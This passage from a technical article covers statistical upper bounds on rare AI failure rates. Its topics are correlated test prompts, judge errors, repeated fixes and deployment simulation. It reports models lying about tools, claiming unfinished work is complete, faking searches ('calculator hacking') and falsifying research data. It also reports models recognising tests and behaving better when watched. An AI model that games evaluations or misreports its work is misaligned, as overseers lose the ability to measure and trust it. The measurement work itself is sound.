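Adding templates raises the effective sample size much more than adding variants of existing ones. With r at 0.2, the effective sample size of 100 templates never exceeds 500, however many variants each has. If the same 3,000 prompts came from 1,000 templates with three variants each, the effective sample size would be about 2,140 and the bound would be 0.14%.

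These bounds are approximate because, as Kaur points out, the design effect corrects a variance, and putting the effective sample size into a formula for exact counts is only a rule of thumb. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between templates according to a beta distribution. With r at 0.2, that model gives a bound of 0.33%, about half the figure in the table. If instead a few bad templates each fail on a fifth of their variants and the others never fail, the correlation is still about 0.2, but the bound is 0.6%. The beta-binomial bound is lower because that model spreads the same overall failure rate over more templates, which makes a test with no failures less likely. The rule of thumb is more cautious than either model, though only slightly more than the second.

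#### Where the correlation comes from

A clean test cannot be used to estimate r. All 3,000 responses passed, so the results don't vary within or between templates, and the formula for r becomes zero divided by zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, but these don't help with a clean test either. They widen the usual margin of error according to how similar the results within each group are, and here that margin is zero, so it stays zero.

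The best estimate of r usually comes from a test of the model before the fix. At the old 5% rate, the same prompts would have produced about 150 false claims. r was about 0.16 if 25 of the templates each failed on a fifth of their variants, and close to zero if every template failed equally often. But the fix may change r. If it removes the scattered failures and leaves one template that fails on nine-tenths of its variants, r rises to about 0.9.

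A developer with no earlier data can assume the worst case, in which all variants of a template pass or fail together. The test then counts as 100 independent trials, and its bound of 3% is not far below the old failure rate. This still assumes that the templates are independent, which would be wrong if the model recognized the whole set as a test (evaluation awareness).

Measured correlations can exceed 0.2. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. Its 2,400 answers were therefore equivalent to only 407 independent answers. The study was not a safety test, and it grouped repeated answers to the same prompt rather than answers to reworded prompts. Answers to reworded prompts can be much less alike, as with the question about xenophobic attitudes.

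Several responses to the same prompt also form a group, and a report can easily confuse the rate per prompt with the rate per response. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Four out of 328 is a valid rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Dividing four by 1,640 would understate that rate, since about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful.

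### Judge errors

Sensitivity, s, is the share of true failures that a judge flags. Specificity, c, is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

a = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

of all responses. Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges:

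p = (a + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Suppose the coding assistant's judge catches 80% of false claims and never raises a false alarm. The judge flags responses at 0.8 times the true rate, so the developer must divide the bound by 0.8. With independent prompts, this raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.125%. With the related prompts and a correlation of 0.2 between flags, it raises the bound from 0.68% to about 0.85%, or 8,500 false claims a day.

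False alarms make low failure rates hard to measure. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses produces about three apparent failures in 3,000 prompts. A true failure rate of one in 10,000 would add only 0.24 flags on average, so the count can't distinguish that rate from zero. Correcting for false alarms can even produce a negative rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model with an estimated specificity of 96.8% decided whether points from different reviewers were similar. The study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. There may still be similar pairs when the corrected rate is zero, but too few for the judge to measure.

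If the judge flags nothing, the developer can ignore specificity, because false alarms could only have added flags. If it flags a few responses, a person can read them all and remove the false alarms. That person should not assume that an unexpected flag is a mistake. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined judges that check answers against source documents. People reviewed 25 flags that looked like false alarms because the answers had avoided a planted error. None was clearly a false alarm, and 22 of the answers contained another error.

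In a large test, false alarms can outnumber true failures by more than a hundred to one. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test cases, of which only 24 were correct. The team then counted a failure only if every repeated run of a judge agreed, chose a suitable model for each judge, and told many of the judges to flag only clear or pervasive failures. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were correct.

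These changes can distort an estimate of the residual rate. Stricter instructions change what counts as a failure, and requiring every run to agree can miss failures that only some runs catch. Repeated runs of one judge also tend to make the same mistakes, so five correlated votes carry less information than five independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to such votes for this reason.

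#### Auditing a judge when failures are scarce

Missed failures are harder to find than false alarms because nobody normally reads the responses that passed. They are also common. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, three of the four model judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. One of them, Fanar, also refused to judge many of the violations because of its safety filter. A tester who counts such refusals as passes will miss even more failures.

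Reading a random sample of passed responses is a slow way to measure sensitivity. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 80% of failures leaves only about one missed failure in every 5,000 passed responses. A tester can instead write artificial failures and count how many the judge catches. Rohlfs and colleagues tested each of 21 judges on between 12 and 79 artificial failures that people had checked, and the final judges caught every one. But the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is only 73.5% when a judge catches 12 out of 12, compared with 95.4% when it catches 79 out of 79.

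The bound should also account for this uncertainty. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the failure count and 2.5% in the sensitivity. With an effective sample size of 441 and a judge that caught 12 out of 12 artificial failures, the bound is (3.7/441)/0.735, or about 1.1%, where 0.735 is the lower bound on sensitivity. With 79 out of 79, it is about 0.9%. Both figures assume that the artificial failures are as hard to catch as real ones. Rohlfs and colleagues left out borderline cases and describe their set as a check on severe failures rather than an estimate of sensitivity in real use.

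Failures from before the fix are more realistic, and the developer has about 150 of them. But the fix may leave behind the failures that are hardest to recognize. Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatant false claims ("I ran the tests") and 40% of vague ones ("this works"). If 90% of the old false claims were blatant, the judge's sensitivity on them is about 90%. If 90% of the remaining ones are vague, its sensitivity falls to about 46%, and the correct bound is about twice the one the developer calculated using 90%.

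Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar gap between two unrelated models, measured by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one set of error rates to correct both models' results can reverse their ranking. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the less accurate model ranked first with high confidence after correction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that safety judges become less reliable on models, attacks and types of harm that differ from those used to validate them. An audit should therefore include both old failures and newly written vague ones, and report the judge's sensitivity on each.

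#### Statistical corrections for model judges

Several recent methods combine a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from a model judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval to the Rogan-Gladen correction that accounts for uncertainty about the judge. Written for failures, the variance of their estimate is approximately

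[a(1 − a)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²,

where people have labeled m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable responses. For rare failures, the last term in the brackets sets a limit that more judge labels cannot remove. With 80% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity and 1,000 labeled acceptable responses, that term alone gives a standard error of about 0.125%, which is larger than a residual rate of 0.1%.

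The method suits behavioral fixes in one respect, because it stays valid when failures are much rarer in the test than in the labeled set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues also calculate when it estimates the failure rate more precisely than the human labels alone. At a residual rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 80%, their condition requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.05%. They tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

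Rare failures are also a problem for related methods. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold, adjusting the passing score for the judge's estimated errors. Their guarantee against passing an unsafe model includes an error term that shrinks as people label more true failures. A main simulation used 100 human labels and a threshold of 25%. At a residual rate of 0.1%, 100 labels would include a failure less than 10% of the time. Feng, Shen and colleagues also warn that their approximation may be imprecise for rare failures.

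Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges based on human labels. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. But if the human labels include no failures, the central range for the judge's sensitivity runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which hardly restricts it. For very rare failures, the developer will learn more from writing example failures to test the judge and reading every response it flags than from any of these formulas.

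### Repeated repairs

A developer whose first fix fails the test will usually try another. Suppose each candidate fix has a true failure rate of 0.1% and is tested on 1,000 new prompts. Each fix then has a 37% chance of passing with no failures. If the developer tests five such fixes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%, even though the one that passes is no better than the rest.

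Repeated attempts also weaken the upper bound. A clean test of 1,000 prompts gives a bound of 0.3%, but among five candidates at that rate, at least one would pass 23% of the time, not 5%. The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the 5% risk of error among the K attempts, so the bound after a clean test becomes

ln(K/0.05)/n.

For five attempts at 1,000 prompts each, this gives a bound of 0.46%. For 100 attempts, it gives only 0.76%, so a developer loses little by counting every attempt. For the coding assistant, with its related prompts and imperfect judge, five attempts raise the bound from 0.85% to 1.3%. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can allow a 2.5% risk for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the risk for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

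The same correction applies when a developer tries several judges and reports the most favorable result. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data, or using a Bonferroni correction if that is impossible.

#### Reusing the test prompts

The simple correction no longer works if the developer uses the failed prompts to make the next candidate. A model trained on three failed prompts may pass all three next time and still fail just as often on prompts outside the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) warns that reusing a test set this way can easily fit a model to it. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that dividing the risk among the attempts is not enough, because each new model depends on how earlier ones did on the same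 data.

The developer can limit the error from repeated testing by learning less from each test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a test set that reveals only whether a candidate passed. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier result was "fail", so no detail about particular prompts could have influenced the next candidate, and the correction for K attempts still holds. Dwork and colleagues' method instead adds noise to the reported score. This works less well here because the noise must be about as large as one failure to hide whether a single prompt failed, and the developer needs to know whether the count was zero or one.

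The simplest approach is to run the final test on fresh prompts. The developer can compare candidates on one set of prompts, choose the best, stop changing it and then test it once on prompts that played no part in the choice. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer labels, also requires the developer to stop changing the model before drawing the test pool. If the developer has used the old 100 templates for repairs, the final test needs new templates, not just new variants of the old ones.

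#### Deciding when to stop

A single test can also give a model several chances to pass if the developer extends it after finding failures. One failure in a test planned for 4,740 prompts gives the same 0.1% bound as no failures in a test of 3,000, so a developer who finds one failure in 3,000 prompts may be tempted to add another 1,740. After a second failure, the developer could extend the test to 6,290 prompts, and after a third to 7,750. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass at one of these four points about 11% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of prompts in advance and reporting the result, whatever it is.

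Another solution is to use a method that remains valid no matter when the developer stops testing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes one family of such methods in terms of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 0.1%, and the gambler starts with one dollar. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so reaching 20 dollars is good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

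One bet multiplies the money by 0.9995/0.999 after each pass and halves it after each failure. The money reaches 20 dollars after about 6,000 clean prompts, twice as many as the rule of three requires, and each failure adds about 1,400 to the number needed. In return, the developer can check after every prompt and continue after a failure. A bet that loses everything at the first failure needs only 3,000 clean prompts, the same as the rule of three.

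Some formulas that allow stopping at any time are far too loose for rare failures. One in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of 3.2 percentage points after 3,000 clean responses and would need about 3.4 million to reach 0.1 percentage points. It uses the same margin whatever the observed failure rate, although results vary much less when failures are rare. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies betting methods to audits that choose new cases based on earlier results. It tests whether failure modes exist but doesn't estimate how often they occur on average, so it does not replace a bound on the residual rate.

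### What a report must state

Published reports often leave out the information needed for these corrections. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. None gave the correlation between related prompts. To let a reader check its bound, a report should state:

- the exact numbers of failures and trials, in the same unit, and the number of responses to each prompt;
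- the number of templates, the number of variants of each, and the source of the assumed correlation;
- the judge's exact version and instructions, how the tester handled refusals to judge, and whether a person read every flag;
- how many known failures the judge caught, out of how many, and where they came from;
- how many candidate fixes and judges the developer tried, and what the developer learned from earlier tests;
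- the planned number of prompts and the rule for stopping;
- the upper bound before and after each correction, with its confidence level.

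## Carrying a test result over to deployment

An upper bound on the failure rate holds only for the test distribution, even after correcting for related prompts, judge errors and repeated repairs. Users may send requests unlike those the developer wrote, and if the fix works less well on those requests, the failure rate in deployment can be far above the bound.

### The transfer rule

Let T(x) be prompt x's share of the test distribution and D(x) its share of the deployment distribution. The test rate is the sum of T(x)q(x) over all prompts, and the deployment rate is the sum of D(x)q(x). Suppose that no prompt the test could contain is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, so that D(x) ≤ wT(x). Those prompts then add at most w times the test rate to the deployment rate. The remaining requests, a share u of deployment, could not have appeared in the test at all. They add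 at most u, which is what they would add if every one of them failed. Together,

deployment rate ≤ w × test rate + u.

Suppose long debugging sessions make up 40% of the coding assistant's real requests but only 2% of its test distribution. Every other kind of request is less common in deployment than in the test, so w is 40% / 2% = 20. If u is zero, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%, or 20,000 false claims a day.

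Only about 60 of the 3,000 test prompts would be debugging sessions. If the fix had no effect on those sessions, and the assistant still made a false claim in 5% of them, there would be a chance of about 5% that all 60 passed. The failure rate would be 0.1% on the test (2% of 5%) and 2% in deployment (40% of 5%), which is 20 times as high. Multiplying the 0.85% bound, which allows for related prompts and an imperfect judge, by the same ratio gives 17%. That is well above the failure rate before the fix, so the developer would learn nothing useful about deployment from the test.

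More testing can reduce the first term of the rule but not the second. If 1% of requests use a feature that the developer added after the test, the second term adds 1 percentage point however many prompts the model passed, so a bound of 2% becomes 3%. A developer with good reason to think that the assistant fails on at most 5% of those requests can add 0.05 percentage points instead of 1.

In practice, a developer can't measure w for individual prompts, because most long prompts occur only once. The developer has to group requests, for example by programming language and length, and compare each group's share of the test prompts with its share of real requests. This assumes that the test prompts in a group fail as often as the real requests in it. Small differences in wording can break that assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity challenges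 in which the UK government's AI Security Institute watched for attacks on targets outside the assigned task. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A tester who put both versions in one group could misjudge the failure rate by a factor of 30.

### Stratified tests and hard tests

A developer who knows the deployment shares can choose the test prompts to match them. In a stratified test, the developer divides requests into groups, tests nₕ prompts from group h, and weights each group's failure rate pₕ by its share of deployment, Wₕ:

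deployment rate = Σ Wₕpₕ.

If no group has a failure, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is about three times the largest value of Wₕ/nₕ, by the rule of three and the transfer rule. With 60 debugging sessions, the bound is 3 × 0.4/60, or 2%. With 1,200 debugging sessions among the 3,000 prompts, it is 0.1%. This bound is lowest when each group's share of the test matches its share of deployment.

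Testing more prompts from a risky group gives a tighter bound on that group's failure rate but a looser bound on the overall rate. Suppose sessions in which a tool has crashed make up 1% of requests. A test of 3,000 prompts in the same proportions as deployment would include 30 from such sessions, and 30 clean results would only show that their failure rate is below about 10%. If the developer instead takes half of the 3,000 prompts from these sessions and sees no failures, the group's bound falls to 0.2%. The overall bound doubles to 0.2%, because only 1,500 prompts now cover the other 99% of requests.

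Tests made up entirely of hard prompts can overstate or understate the failure rate in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT traffic with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. On requests for help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe responses to 16.3% of the hard prompts. In ordinary traffic, the same kind of failure made up 0.024% of all responses.

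GPT-5.4 then scored 0.0% on the same category of hard prompts, but its rate in ordinary traffic was 11.4 per 100,000 responses, down only slightly from 13.2 for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. For extremism, both models scored 0.0% on the hard prompts, but the rate in ordinary traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Prompts that earlier models failed on show whether a new model still fails on them, but it may also fail on others. A test built from the coding assistant's 150 old false claims would have the same weakness.

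### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to bring w close to 1 is to take test prompts from real traffic. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their version deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. What remains is called a prefix.
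2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehavior, then fix the instructions for judging each kind.
4. Have a judge model label the responses. The share it flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and left out business accounts, temporary chats, programming traffic from OpenAI's Codex agent and conversations with attached files. If a product handles any of these, that traffic belongs in u.

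GPT-5 judged 20 categories of behavior, from hateful content to lying about tools. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
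|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Failures per 100,000 responses, for six of the 20 categories.*

The first row is closest to the coding assistant's problem. Lying about tools, which includes inventing tool results, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all the releases. A forecast with that error would put a true rate of 10 per 100,000 at either 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

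#### How it compared with simpler forecasts

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall between releases. Williams and colleagues compared it with the Challenging Prompts on the nine categories that both covered. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model scored zero. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

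The simulation did not pass its main preregistered test, which was to beat the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Each forecast's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed count, so lower scores were better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Neither the March nor the April forecasts passed this test. The simulation did score better than rates estimated from the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

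Many rates hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was often a good forecast of the new one. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use that split to decide which forecast to trust, because nobody knows how much the rates changed until after release. After a behavioral fix, though, the developer has good reason to expect a large change in the rate of the failure it targeted, and forecasting the old rate would assume that the fix did nothing.

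### The calculator-hacking error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behavior, so the method would have given OpenAI a warning.

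The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so anyone relying on the forecast would have expected a large drop, but the rate roughly tripled.

Chance cannot explain an error this large. If the team replayed all of the roughly 200,000 conversations in the GPT-5.2 sample, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. Three cases in a sample of that size give a 95% upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000, and the real rate was nine times that.

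#### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can miss because users send the new model different requests, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real traffic. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / forecast).

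The first ratio compares GPT-5.4 in deployment with GPT-5.4 in simulation on the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The second compares two simulations of the same model, one on old prefixes and one on new, so it measures the effect of changing the prompts. The errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated responses with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed.

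The transfer rule needs an extra factor to cover such errors, because it assumes that the model fails on a given prompt equally often in the test and in deployment. If the model may fail up to g times as often in deployment, the rule becomes

deployment rate ≤ g × w × test rate + u.

Replaying real conversations keeps w small but leaves g unknown. Before release, a developer can get some idea of g by simulating the old model on that model's own traffic and comparing the simulated failure rates with the known ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise. The medians are limited reassurance, since the GPT-5.4 study also had a median error of 1.5, yet its estimate for calculator hacking was off by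 a factor of 21. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

OpenAI also compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic, so that errors common to both would cancel. This comparison suits a behavioral fix well. The developer of the coding assistant could replay the same conversations with the model before and after the fix, then multiply the old model's known deployment rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. The ratio is still correct if the simulation fails to reproduce half of each version's false claims, but it makes the fix look better than it is if the simulation fails to reproduce only the kind of false claim that survives the fix.

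#### Simulating tools

Faithful simulation is hardest for agents because their actions depend on files, websites and services outside the conversation. These may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model supply the tools' responses. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

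The team tested the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge mistakenly picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. But the team had tuned the simulator over several rounds against this kind of judge, and continuations can look real to a judge without containing failures at the real rate. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, which produced simulated failure rates close to the real ones.

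### How rare a failure the simulation can measure

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit matches the sample size for the earlier models. In 200,000 responses, a behavior this rare would appear once on average, far short of the roughly 100 cases needed for a relative error of 10%.

The study also set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehavior in real GPT-5.4 traffic. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, they allowed each a risk of 0.5%. The threshold θ is the rate at which fewer than ten cases would appear with that probability:

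P(fewer than 10 cases in N responses) = 0.005.

Solving this gives an expected count, Nθ, of about 20. N is about 700,000, so θ is about 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004% for the same sample. The threshold is higher mainly because the audit may require ten examples of something nobody has described yet.

The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's traffic. For a product with one million responses a day, this rules out new kinds that would occur more than about 29 times a day, if the audit detects every kind that appears ten times. The only evidence that it does is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common. They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million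 would have less than a 10% chance of containing.

### A version for outside testers

Testers outside an AI company usually have no access to its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors used ChatGPT models for free and agreed to have their chats released. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last response, and judged the results in 19 categories. By the rule of three, a behavior must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample this large.

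Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent traffic but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate, compared with 50% for guessing. Calculator hacking also appeared in GPT-5.1 with WildChat at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were older than the behavior.

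WildChat worked worst for the kind of failure in the coding assistant example. Six categories, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work is complete, depend mostly on the model acting as an agent. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. (Their average error for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, is only 3.6, so the two figures must average the errors differently.) About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Long debugging sessions with tools are almost absent from such data, so for a coding agent w would be very large and u might be most of the traffic.

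Outside testers also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. It is also unclear whether forecasts based on WildChat would be as accurate for other companies' models, since its conversations came from ChatGPT and OpenAI checked the forecasts only against its own traffic.

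### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test result misleading even when the prompts match real requests perfectly. If the model behaves well because it recognizes a test, it will be more likely to fail on the same prompt in deployment. OpenAI writes that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

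Suppose the model recognizes a fraction a of the test prompts as tests, never fails on those, and never mistakes a real request for a test. If recognition is independent of which prompts would otherwise cause failures, the test rate is 1 − a times the deployment rate, so the developer can divide the bound on the test rate by 1 − a. But the model may recognize exactly the prompts on which it would otherwise fail, because prompts that elicit misbehavior often look artificial. The deployment rate could then be as high as the test rate plus a.

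| Share of test prompts recognized | Bound if recognition is unrelated to failure | Bound in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.11% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 50.1% |
| 99% | 10% | 99.1% |

*Both columns start from a test bound of 0.1%.*

Replaying real conversations should make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, and Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways using GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each full conversation and judged whether it was a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

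The other two measures used the chain of thought. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional alignment tests. It reasoned about how it was being monitored or graded ("metagaming") in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of traditional test conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

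These results have two important limits. First, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun in this simulation, whereas a simulation before release gives the new model conversations in which another model wrote the earlier answers, and the new model might notice the difference. Second, the chain of thought shows only what the model writes down, so a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it would score well on the second and third measures.

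Test recognition was a bigger problem when OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's use as a coding agent. On 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for either model at the highest severity level. By the rule of three, zero flags at that level puts an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the failure rate for tasks like these. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In the worst case, this awareness would raise Astra's bound to about one in ten.

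Some of that gap may come from Astra rather than the simulation, because the original traffic came from several older models. OpenAI also found nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so awareness the models stated in their reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. But the news site Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so the true rate of awareness may be higher.

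Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found even more awareness in its own scenarios. Across its tests, Astra said that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. If Astra recognized the research task as a test that often, and behaved well whenever it did, its falsification rate outside a test could be anywhere from about twice the measured 0.17% to about half of all runs.

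## Measuring how often a given prompt produces a failure

Even with realistic prompts, a tester who samples one response per prompt will rarely see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Measuring each prompt's failure probability more accurately can give a more precise estimate of how often the failure still occurs after the fix.

### What one response per prompt misses

The jump from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B was one of five that Angell and colleagues found with their 313 harmful requests.

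| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response at temperature zero | Requests with at least one in 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

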